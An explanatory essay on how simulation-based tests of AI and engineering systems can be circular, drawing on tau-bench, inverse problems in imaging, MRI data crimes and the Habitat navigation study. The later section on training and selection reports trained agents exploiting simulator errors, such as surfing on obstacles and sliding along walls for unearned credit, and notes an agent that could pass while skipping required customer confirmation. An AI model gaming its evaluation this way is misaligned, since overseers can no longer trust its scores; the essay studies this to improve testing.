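# Simulation circularity in validating AI systems, and the adversarial countermodels that expose it

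## What a simulation test consists of

A computer simulation is a program that imitates a real-world process step by step. Scientists first used them in meteorology and nuclear physics, just after the Second World War, and the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Computer Simulations in Science* (2013) lists uses from astrophysics to medicine. Developers of artificial intelligence (AI) use simulations to train systems and to test them before release. A driving program may run on virtual roads, a robot may work in a virtual warehouse, and a chatbot may talk with a second chatbot that plays the customer.

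Developers expect a system that does well in a simulation test to do well on real roads or with real customers. This inference weakens if the simulator shares the assumptions they used to design, train or select the system, because a wrong assumption then does no harm during the test and shows up only after release. "Simulation circularity" is a descriptive label, not an established technical term, for validating a system in a simulator that shares the assumptions the validation should check. Several fields have other names for the problem, such as the "inverse crime" in computational mathematics.

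### Why developers simulate

The most obvious reason is cost. *τ-bench* (Yao, Shinn and colleagues, 2024) tests customer-service agents by having a language model, a program trained on large amounts of text to produce more of it, play the customer. With 2024 models, one retail conversation cost 38 cents for the agent and 23 cents for the simulated customer.

Speed also matters because companies often replace the model inside a product. Anthropic's *Demystifying evals for AI agents*, a guide for developers, says that teams without automated tests face weeks of manual testing whenever a new model appears, while teams with them can upgrade in days. Automated tests also run without real users, so developers can find faults before customers do.

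Testers can also repeat a simulated conversation under the same conditions, which they can't do with a human customer, and the repetition can reveal problems that a single trial hides. In the 2024 experiments by Yao and colleagues, GPT-4o, the best model tested, solved about 61 percent of the retail tasks on a single attempt, but its rate of solving the same task on all eight of eight attempts was below 25 percent.

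Testers cannot stage some situations at all. In a survey of safety testing for autonomous vehicles and aircraft, Corso, Moss, Koren and colleagues (2020) give the danger of real-world trials during development as a reason to simulate. The U.S. Department of Defense's *Modeling and Simulation Verification, Validation, and Accreditation for Operational Test and Evaluation* (2024) permits simulation for scenarios that live tests cannot create because of scale, safety concerns or the limits of the test site, and for enemy weapons that the testers do not have.

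The main way to check a simulator is to compare its output with observations, but people often use simulation where observations are scarce. For example, a simulated near-collision is valuable because real ones are rare, which also means there are few real ones to compare it with.

### The five pieces

Engineers commonly describe a simulation test as placing a system in an environment with disturbances that may make it fail. They often treat the system as a black box, judging it only by its behaviour. According to *Co-simulation-Based Safety-Assessment of Black-Box Maritime Cyber-Physical Systems* (2026), a system is a black box when its inner workings are unknown, too complex to reason about, or hidden by their owner. Large AI models usually meet at least one of these conditions.

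To trace assumptions in a simulation test, it helps to divide the environment into the starting situations, the rules by which the simulated world changes, and the other agents or users in it. With the system under test and the scorer, the test then has five parts, and an assumption can enter through any of them.

In the instruction for one τ-bench task, a customer named Mei Davis wants to return a water bottle and to exchange a pet bed and an office chair for the cheapest versions. If the shop can do only one, she wants whichever saves her more money, and she wants to hear both amounts. She is also in debt, sad today and very brief. The shop allows one return or one exchange per delivered order, so the agent has to work out that the return saves her more, quote both amounts and book the return.

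The system under test is the AI system whose behaviour the testers want to judge. Here it includes the language model, the software that lets the model look up orders and book returns, and the text that instructs it in the shop's policy. Anthropic likewise describes a test of "an agent" as a test of the model and its surrounding software working together. Testers tacitly assume that the shop will deploy the same combination. If the company trims the instructions after the test, perhaps to save on running costs, it releases a system that nobody has tested. Yao and colleagues measured the effect of removing the policy text from GPT-4o's instructions. In retail tasks, where the rules are close to common sense, its success rate fell only from 61.2 to 56.8 percent. In airline tasks, where the rules are more intricate, it fell from 33.2 to 10.8 percent.

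The starting situations are the states of the world in which the runs begin. τ-bench has 115 retail tasks and 50 airline tasks, each with a database of customers and orders or reservations, and an instruction for the simulated customer. The task writers made every instruction specific enough that the company's policy allows exactly one correct outcome. This makes scoring easy but relies on the assumption that customers know what they want. The writers tried each task on an agent running GPT-4 Turbo, read the transcript and reworded the instruction until they saw no ambiguity left. Yao and colleagues acknowledge that this introduces some implicit bias. GPT-4 Turbo was also one of the models they went on to test, so it had influenced the tasks used to test it.

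The rules of the simulated world determine what happens when the agent acts. In τ-bench these are short computer programs that change the database in a fixed way: a valid request for a return always succeeds, and an invalid one always produces the same error message. The designers say they began from the "simplest possible" databases, tools and policies, modelled loosely on real ones. This simplicity kept the pieces consistent, but it also means that only the agent can alter the records. No other shopper buys the last office chair while Mei Davis is deciding, and no payment service fails halfway through. Under these rules, an agent that never checks whether its last action took effect will do as well as one that does.

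Other agents or users are anything else in the simulation that makes choices. Here there is only a customer, played by GPT-4 from the written instruction and the conversation so far. The customer's wording varies from run to run, but the request stays the same. The designers assume that a language model following a script behaves enough like a person with a problem, but they list several ways it may not, including weak arithmetic and poor memory over a long conversation. In one transcript, the simulated customer accepted a lamp on the agent's recommendation without checking its features. Yao and colleagues reply that real customers also differ in skill and attention, and that the agent should cope. That is reasonable, but it doesn't establish that simulated customers are careless in the same ways, or as often, as real ones.

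The scorer decides whether a finished run passes. For Mei Davis, it checks whether the final database matches the one correct outcome and whether the agent's replies contain the figures 54.04 and 41.64. Each check yields 1 or 0, and the score is their product, so the agent must pass both. The scorer assumes that these checks capture good service, but it can pass a bad run or fail a good one. Yao and colleagues note that an agent could book the return without asking the customer to confirm, which breaks the shop's policy, and still pass. In τ²-bench, the successor to τ-bench, the scorer failed Claude Opus 4.5 on an airline task. Anthropic reports that its model had found a loophole in the airline's policy and worked out a better solution for the customer than the one the task writers had in mind.

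A bad score, then, does not always mean a bad system. When Yao and colleagues reviewed 40 failed retail runs, they traced 36 to the agent and 4 to typing errors or ambiguities in the customer's instruction. Researchers seldom inspect successful runs this way, so a flaw in the scorer or the simulated customer that raises scores can remain for a long time.

### Verification and validation

Simulation engineers verify a simulator by checking whether the program computes what its designers intended, and validate it by checking whether the result matches the world well enough for its intended use. The U.S. Department of Defense's *DoD Modeling and Simulation Verification, Validation, and Accreditation* (2024) defines verification as a comparison with the developer's own description and specifications, and validation as a comparison with the real world "from the perspective of the specific intended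 use".

The simulated shop has a rule that customers can exchange only delivered orders. A programmer verifies that the simulator enforces this rule by requesting an exchange for an undelivered order and checking for the error message. A simulator can pass every verification check and still behave unlike any real shop, so validating it requires information from outside the program, such as how real shops handle exchanges, what their customers ask for and how often an order's recorded status is wrong.

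Developers use "validation" to mean both checking a simulator against the world and testing an AI system in a simulator. The second depends on the first. If nobody has compared the simulated customers with real ones, a high score shows only that the agent handles simulated customers well.

How closely a simulation must match reality depends on what it is used for. Sargent's tutorial on simulation models uses a 1979 definition that requires satisfactory accuracy within the model's domain of applicability, consistent with its intended application. The University of York's *Using simulation*, part of its guidance on the safety of robots and autonomous systems, gives an example. To test a vehicle's sensing, engineers need simulated sensor data that closely resemble real data and an accurate model of environmental effects, presumably such as rain or glare, but they don't need a detailed model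 of how the vehicle moves. A test of emergency braking would have different priorities, and a simulator that was good enough for testing the sensors might be useless for it.

Likewise, if the shop's developers want to know whether an agent can operate the returns tool, the simulated customer does not have to be very realistic. If they want to forecast what share of real customers will leave with their problem solved, they need simulated customers who hesitate, misremember and change their minds about as often as real people do. The stakes also matter. The U.S. Department of Defense tells its agencies to match the effort of checking a simulation to the importance and risk of the decision it will inform, and it approves simulations only for a stated use.

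In practice, the two questions are hard to separate. Modellers often choose equations partly because a computer can solve them in reasonable time, and sometimes choose them so that one error cancels another. According to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy, the philosopher Eric Winsberg concludes that nobody can check the equations and the computation separately in such cases. Pronskikh (2019), in *Computer Modeling and Simulation*, writes that when a simulation disagrees with an experiment, it may therefore be impossible to tell whether the cause is a coding error or a wrong model. He thinks modellers can reduce this problem through discipline, and recommends leaving verified models unaltered during validation and simulating the same target with two or more different models. Using different models can help expose circularity, but only if they differ in the assumption at issue, because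 two simulators built on the same mistake will agree with each other.

### Reference runs, regimes and countermodels

A reference run is a simulated run under the conditions the designers expect, usually the ones they used to build or tune the system. In the shop, it might involve a polite customer with a single clear request and an order whose records are correct.

Those conditions belong to a regime, which is a set of operating conditions under which the environment follows one pattern. A warehouse robot faces one regime on dry floors and another on wet floors, and a service agent faces one with cooperative customers and another with customers who try to cheat the shop. Similarly, the U.S. Department of Defense approves a simulation only after engineers have checked it for the region of operating conditions in which they intend to use it. Good results in one regime are evidence about another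 only if there is a separate reason to think they carry over.

The term countermodel comes from logic. An argument is valid if its conclusion holds in every case in which its premises hold, and a countermodel is a case where the premises hold and the conclusion fails. Take the argument "everyone who received a refund had placed an order; Ana placed an order; therefore Ana received a refund". A world in which Ana ordered a lamp and kept it makes both premises true and the conclusion false, and that is enough to defeat the argument. (Naomi Oreskes and colleagues objected in 1994 that validity is a property of logical arguments alone, and that calling a simulation "valid" breeds overconfidence.)

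In a simulation test, the premises are the developers' evidence, and the conclusion is that the system will work. A countermodel is a model of the environment that fits this evidence as well as the reference simulator does, but in which the system fails.

Suppose a shop keeps records of completed exchanges but no transcripts, and the records show many customers exchanging two items at once. The developers build a simulated customer who names both items in the first message. Their agent submits an exchange as soon as it has the details of one request, and it passes every run. But customers who mention the second item only when asked whether there is anything else would have left the same records if the shop's human clerks always asked. With these customers, the agent would submit the first item without asking, and because the shop permits one exchange per order, the second item could no longer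 be exchanged. Yao and colleagues saw GPT-4o make a mistake much like this one with a customer who wanted to exchange "a couple of items". The developers therefore cannot tell from the records whether the agent will fail in the real shop, where customers may well name everything at the start. To find out, they would need to observe how real customers bring up their second item.

The sim-to-real gap is the difference between a system's performance in simulation and its performance in the world. An agent that satisfies 90 percent of simulated customers and 70 percent of real ones has a gap of 20 percentage points. The term comes from robotics, and *Mind the Sim2Real Gap in User Simulation for Agentic Tasks* (2026) applies it to language models that simulate customers. Developers need results from real use to measure the gap, but they can look for a countermodel before release, using the evidence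 they already have.

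## Why a test that shares the system's assumptions proves little

### A braking test

Suppose a warehouse robot travels at 5 metres per second and has to stop when something blocks its way. If it brakes as hard as the grip of its tyres allows, its stopping distance is v²/(2μg), where v is the speed, g is the acceleration due to gravity (9.81 m/s²), and μ is the coefficient of friction, which is higher for floors with better grip. The engineers assume a coefficient of 0.7 and calculate a stopping distance of 1.82 metres. They add half a metre for safety, so the robot starts braking when an obstacle is 2.32 metres away.

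They then test the robot in a simulator where they have also set the friction to 0.7. It stops in time in all 1,000 runs, which use different routes, obstacles and loads. But the formula doesn't include the route or the weight of the load, so as a test of braking, every run just repeats the engineers' calculation on paper that 1.82 is less than 2.32.

Statisticians use the rule of three for such results. If a system passes all of n independent trials, its failure rate is below about 3/n with 95 percent confidence. (A system that fails at rate p passes all n trials with probability (1 − p)ⁿ, which drops to 5 percent when p is about 3/n.) For 1,000 runs the limit is 0.3 percent. This limit holds, but only for further runs in the same simulator.

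Some floors in the real warehouse are wet, with a friction of 0.4. On these floors the robot needs 3.19 metres to stop, and it hits the obstacle at 2.6 metres per second. If 5 percent of stops happen entirely on wet floors and the rest entirely on dry ones, then 5 percent of stops fail, which is almost 17 times the limit the engineers calculated. A million successful runs on the simulated dry floor would lower that limit to 0.0003 percent, but the real failure rate would still be 5 percent. If the simulated floor had been wet as often as the real one, 60 runs would have given the engineers a 95 percent chance of seeing at least one collision.

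A shared assumption does not have to be exactly right. The half-metre margin is enough for any floor with a friction coefficient above about 0.55, so the engineers' assumption could have been wrong by a fair amount without causing harm. But they could not have used this simulator to find out whether it was wrong.

### How much a pass is worth

Passing a test is evidence that a system is sound only to the extent that an unsound system would have failed it. The likelihood ratio measures the strength of this evidence. It is the probability that a sound system passes divided by the probability that an unsound one does. By Bayes' theorem, a pass multiplies the odds that the system is sound by this ratio.

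Suppose that before the test, the developers put the probability that their system is sound at 0.80, or odds of 4 to 1, and that sound systems always get a perfect score. If unsound systems also get one 98 percent of the time, a perfect score multiplies the odds by 1/0.98, or about 1.02, and raises the probability to 0.803. If unsound systems get one only 20 percent of the time, the same score multiplies the odds by 5, to 20 to 1, and raises the probability to 0.95.

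Repeating the test doesn't help much. The likelihood ratios from two tests can be multiplied only if an unsound system that has passed the first test is no more likely than other unsound systems to pass the second. A robot that passed 1,000 runs because the simulated floor was dry will pass the next 1,000 for the same reason.

The ratio also depends on what is wrong with the system. If a software fault delays the brakes by 0.2 seconds, the robot travels a further metre and hits the obstacle in every simulated run, so the dry simulator is an excellent test for that fault. For a wrong friction value the ratio is exactly 1, because the robot passes whether the value is right or wrong. A figure such as 98 percent is therefore an average over all the ways the system might be unsound, weighted by how likely each is. Using the same simulator to choose among candidate systems raises the figure further,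 because candidates that would fail the final test never reach it.

Developers can estimate the share of faults a test catches by deliberately adding faults to the system and counting how many the test detects. But the faults they think of adding are probably not the ones hidden in their own assumptions.

### The inverse crime

Applied mathematicians have discussed this kind of circularity for over thirty years. In a forward problem, they calculate the measurements that a known object would produce. In an inverse problem, they work back from measurements to an unknown object, as a hospital scanner's computer does when it turns signals into a picture of a knee. Testing a program for an inverse problem requires cases with known answers, so researchers often invent an object, calculate the measurements it would produce and check whether the program recovers the object. If they calculate the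 measurements with the same model that the program uses to work back, they commit an "inverse crime".

Colton and Kress (2017), in *Looking Back on Inverse Scattering Theory*, describe the origin of the term "inverse crime". In inverse scattering, researchers infer an object's shape from the way it scatters sound or radio waves. No exact formula gives the scattered wave for the incoming waves they usually study, so they have to test their programs on computed data. As new programs multiplied in the late 1980s and early 1990s, people in the field noticed that some tests were trivial. Colton and Kress concluded that the data must come from a method with "no connection" to the program under test. As far as they know, the term first appeared in print in their 1993 monograph.

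A textbook chapter, *Naïve Reconstructions and Inverse Crimes*, demonstrates the effect by removing blur from a signal f, a list of 64 numbers. The blur mixes each number with its neighbours, which can be written as multiplication by a matrix A, so the blurred data are Af. To remove the blur, the program multiplies by the inverse matrix, A⁻¹. If the data came from the same A, the result is A⁻¹Af, which is f, and the reconstruction looks perfect. Any other invertible matrix used in both steps would give the same result, even one unrelated to the blur of a real camera.

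The chapter then repeats the test without the crime, using data from a slightly wider blur (a width setting of 0.041 instead of 0.04), calculated at 1,000 points and interpolated to the program's 64. The same program no longer recovers the signal well, because multiplying by A⁻¹ greatly amplifies small discrepancies. Adding 1 percent random noise to the original data also makes the reconstruction useless.

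*Noise, Model Mismatch, and the Inverse Crime*, a set of lecture notes, expresses the missing difficulty as a term in an equation. Let K be the model inside the reconstruction program and K_sim the model that produced the data, and let x and x_sim be the object as each model represents it. With noise e, the data y are

y = Kx + (K_sim x_sim − Kx) + e.

The bracket is the model error, which is everything about the measurement that the program's model leaves out. If K also produced the data, the bracket is zero by construction. For the robot, the model error is the difference between the real stopping distance and the assumed one, which is 1.37 metres on the wet floor and zero in the simulator.

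#### Wirgin's objection

In *The inverse crime* (2004), Wirgin questions the advice that the model used to generate test data should have "no connection" to the model used for reconstruction. He asks what "no connection" means, what following the advice achieves, whether one should always follow it, and whether reconstruction with the same model is always trivial. He studies the smallest possible case, with one unknown number φ and one measurement.

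In Wirgin's first example, the data come from the formula a₁φ + a₂φ², and the program looks for the number ε that gives the same value in that formula. The right answer, ε = φ, is one solution, but ε = −φ − a₁/a₂ is another. In his second example, the task is to find the height φ of a flat mirror from the wave it reflects. Even with the correct model of reflection, every height φ + nπ/k fits the measurement, where n is any whole number and k depends on the wave's frequency. So a reconstruction from the same model isn't necessarily trivial, because it can reveal that the measurement doesn't determine the answer. Wirgin uses the formula for the heights to resolve the ambiguity. Only the false heights change with the frequency, so measuring at two or more frequencies singles out the true one.

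Wirgin then gives the program a simpler formula than the one that made the data, a₁ε instead of a₁ε + a₂ε². The program now finds a single, wrong answer, φ + (a₂/a₁)φ², where φ is the true value. With a₂/a₁ = 0.5 and φ = 0.4, it returns 0.48, an error of 20 percent. He concludes that anyone who wants an accurate answer should not follow Colton and Kress's advice.

This argument is good for deciding how to build a reconstruction program but poor for deciding how to test it. If real measurements follow the quadratic formula and the program uses the linear one, its users will get the 20 percent error however its developers tested it. Testing with data from an unconnected model lets the developers see the error in advance. Wirgin's point about the mirror is still correct, and it shows that researchers can learn something from a circular test. He adds that he does not claim his three examples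 are universal.

#### Remedies

The usual remedy is to produce the test data in a different way. *EIT Reconstruction Algorithms* (2003), a review of a technique that images the body with small electric currents, recommends an independent model. Failing that, researchers should at least use a much finer mesh, the grid of cells on which the computer solves the equations, and it should not be a strict refinement of the program's own mesh. Splitting each cell into smaller ones keeps the old cell boundaries, so the edges of a simulated object may lie exactly where the program can draw them. The review also recommends describing simulated noise exactly, because "5% random noise" could mean 5 percent of each measurement or 5 percent of the largest, which might obscure the small ones.

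A different mesh is a small change, since the equations stay the same. *Asteroid models from generalised projections* (2020), which is about inferring an asteroid's shape from observations, calls for differences in the noise, in how the surface scatters light and in how the computer represents the surface. The check in *AdjointFlow* (2026) is mild by that standard. The researchers trained a reconstruction system on data from one numerical scheme and tested it on data from less accurate versions of that scheme, which made a negligible difference in their seismic-imaging test. This gives some reassurance about numerical error, but testing whether the system tolerates wrong physics would have required changing the physics.

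Researchers often try to avoid the inverse crime by adding random noise to the data. Trad and Sanchez, in *Toward Realistic Modelling, Imaging and Inversion Testing* (2023), explain why this is not enough for seismic imaging, which maps rock layers from the echoes of artificial shocks. When the same program generates the data and maps the rock from them, its own errors become useful information. For example, if the program produces a false echo from the edge of the simulated region in both steps, it can use that echo as if extra sensors surrounded the rock. Adding random noise doesn't remove this advantage. Trad and Sanchez recommend changing the cell size, so that the program can't reproduce the false echoes, and simulating the data with more complete physics than the imaging program contains.

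One can also change the reconstruction method to allow for model error. The University of Eastern Finland's *Bayesian Approximation Error Approach* treats this error as an extra random quantity. Researchers typically estimate the size of the error by comparing a simplified model with a more accurate one, so they still need a model that is accurate in the relevant respect.

#### Learned systems

What counts as the same model is less clear with a neural network. *Data driven regularization by projection* (2019) presents a method that learns to reconstruct images from pairs of images and measurements. The same software produced the training pairs and the test data, but the method's developers deny committing an inverse crime, because the method uses only the pairs and never the measurement model itself. They add that in practice one device may well supply both the training data and the new measurements.

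If the same device supplies both the training data and the data the system will be used on, a test on more of that data resembles use. But many developers train on simulated pairs and then apply the system to real measurements. The system has then absorbed the simulator's assumptions, and testing it on more simulated pairs can't reveal whether those assumptions are wrong. *Noise, Model Mismatch, and the Inverse Crime* takes this view and considers the danger greater in deep learning than in classical methods, because a network can pick up every simplification in its training data without anyone noticing.

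### Data crimes

Researchers can make a test circular without running a simulator or knowing that the test and the system share an assumption. *Implicit data crimes* (Shimron, Tamir and colleagues, 2022) examines this problem in magnetic resonance imaging (MRI). An MRI scanner measures the strengths of the spatial frequencies that make up an image, from broad shapes to fine detail, and a computer converts these measurements into the image. Scans are slow, so researchers develop algorithms that produce a good image from a fraction of the measurements.

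To test such an algorithm, researchers take a complete set of measurements, delete most of it and compare the reconstruction with the image from the complete set. Few public databases contain raw measurements, but many contain finished images, so researchers often download images and convert them back into "measurements". But scanners and databases have already processed these images, in ways that make the deleted part easier to guess.

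To measure the size of this effect, Shimron and colleagues took knee scans from a public database of raw measurements and prepared several versions with different amounts of processing. They trained and tested three kinds of algorithm on each version separately. One was a neural network. The other two, compressed sensing and dictionary learning, rely on regularities in images that make it possible to describe them with few numbers.

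The first kind of processing was zero-padding, which many commercial scanners apply to make images look smoother. The scanner surrounds the real measurements with zeros before converting them into an image. When a researcher converts the image back, the real measurements occupy only the centre of the data. Test procedures usually keep more samples from the centre than from the edges, so they keep more of the real data than the researcher thinks. In one calculation, the procedure nominally kept 17 percent of the data, as in a scan six times faster than normal. With padding that doubled the width and height of the data, it kept 24 or 38 percent of the real measurements, depending on how strongly it favoured the centre. In the reconstruction tests, the same padding lowered the measured error by 26 to 42 percent, although none of the algorithms had improved.

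The second was JPEG compression, which discards fine detail to save storage space. With heavy compression, the measured error fell by 15 to 67 percent, depending on the algorithm and how much of the data the test deleted. The scores improved even though the images looked worse, because the reference image had gone through the same compression and the scorer was comparing one degraded image with another.

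The researchers then imitated use in a hospital, where the algorithm receives unprocessed measurements. A network trained on padded data performed up to 47 percent worse on unpadded data than on padded data. The images were blurrier, and some fine details in the meniscus, a part of the knee that doctors often need to examine, were barely visible.

Because the researchers controlled the processing, it almost certainly caused the change in scores. The study doesn't show how many published results have this problem. Shimron and colleagues say they increasingly see public data used this way when reviewing papers. They also note that 73.3 percent of websites contain JPEG images, but that is weak evidence about medical databases.

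A later study gives a mathematical account of a related case. Most hospital scanners skip some measurements and fill the gaps by combining signals from several receiver coils, so a public dataset that looks complete may be partly calculated. Frenklak, Arefeen and Tamir (2026), in *Theoretical Bounds on Parallel Imaging Implicit Data Crimes*, describe a test on such data with three sets of points: those the scanner really measured (P), those the test keeps (R) and the full grid (F). Write W(A,B) for the calculation that fills in the points of B from those of A. The test compares a reconstruction by way of R with one directly from P, so the error it reports depends on

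W(P,R) W(R,F) − W(P,F).

If the scanner measured every point, P is the full grid and the test is fair. If the test keeps exactly the points that the scanner measured, P and R are the same. The difference between the two routes is then zero, so a perfect score is possible whatever the knee looks like. For cases between these extremes, Frenklak and colleagues derive an upper limit on the reported error that depends only on the sampling patterns and the coils, not on the image.

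Their small experiments used an artificial object of 32 by 32 pixels and methods simpler than neural networks, and the calculation takes a great deal of computing power for larger images. When the artificial scanner skipped every other line, the limit on the reported error was only slightly lower than with complete data.

Researchers can avoid both problems by having the scanner skip measurements, instead of deleting them afterwards. *Accelerating Stroke MRI With Diffusion Probabilistic Models* (2026) reports a trial of this on one healthy volunteer, in which the two procedures gave images of similar quality. The researchers present the trial only as a demonstration that the approach is feasible.

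### Whether several simulators are better than one

If one simulator may share a mistake with the system, an obvious response is to use several. Philosophers of science have argued about this approach since 1966, when the biologist Richard Levins defended what he called robust theorems in *The Strategy of Model Building in Population Biology*. He observed that every model in his field contained plainly false simplifications. To find out whether a result came from the biology or from a simplification, he proposed deriving it from several models that simplify in different ways. He summarized the idea as "our truth is the intersection of independent lies". His example was the claim that species in uncertain environments evolve to tolerate a broad range of conditions, which he supported with three such models.

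In *A Critical Assessment of Levins's The Strategy of Model Building in Population Biology* (1993), Steven Orzack and Elliott Sober objected that agreement among models is not an observation of the world. If we know that at least one of the models is true, then whatever they all imply is true. But if we know that every model is false, or don't know whether any is true, it is hard to see why their agreement should count as evidence, since they may agree because of something they have in common. Orzack and Sober also asked what it means to call models independent when they describe the same process and share many assumptions.

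Levins replied in the same year that the support should come from the part the models share. If a result follows from a common core combined with each of several simplifications, it probably doesn't depend on the simplifications, and biologists can concentrate on checking the core against nature. This seems right, and it makes his claim more modest, because agreement among the models rules out only some explanations of a result and observation has to rule out the others.

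Climate scientists compare predictions from different models run by research groups around the world. Wendy Parker (2011), in *When Climate Models Agree*, examined whether agreement among models makes a prediction likely to be true, should greatly increase scientists' confidence in it, or makes the existing evidence for it more secure. She found that the conditions for each inference do not hold for present-day models. Modelling groups borrow components from one another and represent small-scale processes such as cloud formation in similar ways, so their models can be wrong together. Also, no one assembled the models to cover the range of plausible alternatives. Parker was not arguing that the predictions are false, and many of them have other support, including basic physics and past observations.

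Suppose the warehouse robot has passed the earlier circular test, which left the probability that it is sound at 0.803. The engineers buy a second simulator from another company, with different code and better graphics, and again set the friction to 0.7. A robot with the wrong friction value passes this test too, so the probability hardly changes. Now suppose the engineers instead measure the friction at many places in the warehouse and use those values in the second simulator. If only 20 percent of the unsound robots that passed the first test pass this one, a pass raises the probability to 0.95. The gain comes from the measurements, so the engineers could have achieved it by putting them into the first simulator.

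### What circular tests are good for

Researchers who warn against the inverse crime still run circular tests, usually at the start of a project, partly to find programming errors. *Naïve Reconstructions and Inverse Crimes* points out that developers who begin with real measurements may struggle to find the source of a problem, whereas with simulated data they can check each new part of the program in turn. *EIT Reconstruction Algorithms* treats a test with the same model and no noise as a natural first step, and a failure there as a sign of a fault in the program. If the robot's programmer had typed 1.32 metres instead of 2.32, the robot would have hit the obstacle in every run. A failed circular test is often more informative than a passed one, because developers can't blame the failure on a difference between the simulator and the world.

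A circular test can also reveal a weakness in the method itself, as Wirgin's mirror did. *Sediment Concentration Estimation via Multiscale Inverse Problem and Stochastic Homogenization* (2025) includes a test labelled "inverse crime", in which two versions of a method recovered the target well, but one also produced false ripples near the boundary. Since the data came from the method's own model, a mismatch between data and model could not have caused the ripples. The researchers had a way to smooth them out.

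Trad and Sanchez use the circular result as an upper limit on quality. They had simulated seismic data from an outside source, made with software and settings they did not know, for a region with six small reservoirs between and under layers of salt. Their program produced a reasonable image from these data. They then simulated the data again with their own software and obtained an image in which all six reservoirs were perfectly clear. When they used a different simulation method and included echoes that bounce off the surface more than once, the quality fell about halfway back to that of the first image. They think the absence of these echoes explains most of the improvement in the circular test, so they can work on removing the echoes better, which should bring the ordinary image closer to the limit.

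Some researchers defend circular tests as a way to compare methods. *Loss Functions for Neural Networks for Image Processing* (2015) compares different ways of scoring a network's errors during training. The researchers concede that they arguably committed the inverse crime, because the same process made their training and test data. But they wanted to know which option was best with everything else equal. They expected the ranking to survive a change in the data, and it did when they varied the amount of blur in the test images.

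Testing on processed data can change which algorithm ranks first. Shimron and colleagues accept that comparisons on such data are sometimes useful, but warn that readers compare some figures across papers, such as how much an algorithm speeds up a scan. In their tests, when half of the uncompressed data was deleted, the neural network had a lower error than compressed sensing, 0.0064 against 0.0091. On heavily compressed images, the network had the higher error, 0.0036 against 0.0030. A researcher who had only the compressed images would have chosen the algorithm that did worse on the uncompressed data.

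## How training and selection exploit a simulator's errors

The engineers chose the warehouse robot's friction value before they ran any simulation, so the dry simulated floor hid their mistake but did not cause it. Often, a simulator also shapes the system being tested. Developers may train the system in it for millions of steps, keep the version that scores best there and then report that score. Training and selection favour anything that raises the simulated score, including behaviour that works only because the simulator is wrong. Researchers call it simulator exploitation when a system scores well this way.

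*Sim2Real Predictivity* (Kadian, Truong and colleagues, 2019) mentions two well-known cases. Researchers evolving simulated creatures to move got tall ones that fell over and somersaulted instead of walking. Agents that OpenAI trained to play hide-and-seek exploited their simulator's physics to "surf" on top of obstacles.

### What a high score contains

The score of a system in a simulator has three parts:

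simulated score = real performance + simulator bias + sampling noise.

Real performance is how often the system succeeds in the world. Simulator bias is the gap between simulated and real success rates that would remain even with unlimited simulated runs. Sampling noise is the random error from using a limited number of runs. The bias depends on the system as well as the simulator. For example, a simulated floor that is too dry inflates the success rate of a robot that brakes late but doesn't affect that of a robot that brakes very early.

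The simulator's bias can change which candidate developers choose only if it differs between candidates. For example, one system might succeed 75 percent of the time in the world and be scored accurately, while another succeeds 65 percent of the time but is overestimated by 15 points. The second system scores 80 percent in the simulator, so developers pick it even though it is worse. In general, the highest-scoring candidate probably has better real performance than most, but also a larger bias and more luck.

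Luck alone can raise the top score in a group of equally good systems. If twenty systems each succeed 70 percent of the time, in the simulator and in the world, and each is tested 100 times, their scores have a standard deviation of √(0.7 × 0.3 / 100), or about 4.6 percentage points. The highest of twenty draws from a normal distribution is on average 1.87 standard deviations above the mean, so the best score averages about 78.6 percent under this approximation. The exact figure is about 78.3 percent. The developers can correct this error by retesting the winner with new random seeds, the numbers that determine the random events in a simulation. Its new score will average 70 percent.

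Retesting the winner on fresh seeds does not remove the bias from its score. Suppose all twenty systems still have a real success rate of 70 percent, but their biases vary around zero with a standard deviation of 5 points. The best observed score then averages about 82.7 percent, including 5.8 points of luck and 6.9 of bias. On fresh seeds the winner averages 76.9 percent, though its real success rate is still 70 percent. Testing each system 10,000 times instead of 100 almost eliminates the luck, but it raises the winner's average bias to 9.3 points, because luck no longer interferes with selecting the system whose score the simulator inflates most.

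These systems were equally good, which is the worst case for selection. If their real performance instead varied with a standard deviation of 10 points, and the developers ran enough tests to eliminate luck, choosing by simulated score would be well worth doing. On average, the winner would be 16.7 points better than the typical candidate, although its simulated score would still be 4.2 points too high.

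The winner's bias also tends to grow with the number of candidates. The highest of 1,000 draws from a normal distribution lies, on average, about 3.2 standard deviations above the mean. If the systems were equally good and their biases had a standard deviation of 5 points, the winner's bias would average about 16 points. Training resembles selection from a far larger set, but it repeatedly adjusts one system in whatever direction raised its score, so it can reach errors that a random sample of systems would almost never find.

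### Agents that slid along walls

Kadian and colleagues measured how well Habitat, a popular simulator, predicted the performance of a real robot. In a 2019 competition run in Habitat, agents had to navigate an unfamiliar building and stop within 20 centimetres of a given point, using a camera and information about their position.

Kadian and colleagues ran the real tests with a small wheeled robot in a 6.5 by 10 metre room. They arranged cardboard obstacles in three ways, scanned each arrangement with a 3D camera and loaded the scans into Habitat, so that the robot and the simulated agent faced the same room. They trained nine agents entirely in simulation, with different sensors and simulator settings, and kept the version of each that scored best in simulated validation. In each arrangement, each agent attempted five routes, three times on the robot and three times in Habitat. There were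 810 runs in total, and the 405 on the robot took about 40 hours.

They then calculated the correlation between the agents' simulated and real scores. A correlation near 1 means that real scores rise almost linearly with simulated ones, and a correlation near 0 means that simulated scores barely help predict real ones. Under the competition's settings, the correlation for success rate was only 0.18. All but one of the agents succeeded in almost every simulated run, but their success on the robot varied widely. The correlation was 0.603 for a path score, which is zero for a failed run and higher for a successful run the closer the agent's route is to the shortest one.

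One cause was Habitat's collision rule, which let an agent that drove into a wall at an angle slide along it. Many video games use the same rule to make movement smoother for players. The real robot had bump sensors that made it stop instead. The scorer made the error worse because it measured each movement as a straight line from start to finish. When an agent slid around an obstacle, this line could pass through the obstacle, so the agent got credit for a shortcut that no robot could take.

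Kadian and colleagues changed the simulator so that agents stopped on contact. The table compares the two versions. Neither adds random errors to the agents' movements.

| Simulator setting | Correlation, success rate | Correlation, path score | Pairs of agents ranked in the wrong order, out of 36 | Simulated minus real path score |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Sliding on | 0.18 | 0.603 | 9 | −0.16 to +0.25 |
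| Sliding off | 0.844 | 0.875 | 5 | −0.16 to +0.03 |

The last column shows each agent's bias, plus some noise. With sliding on, Habitat overestimated one agent's performance by 25 points and underestimated another's by 16. Turning sliding off removed nearly all of the overestimation.

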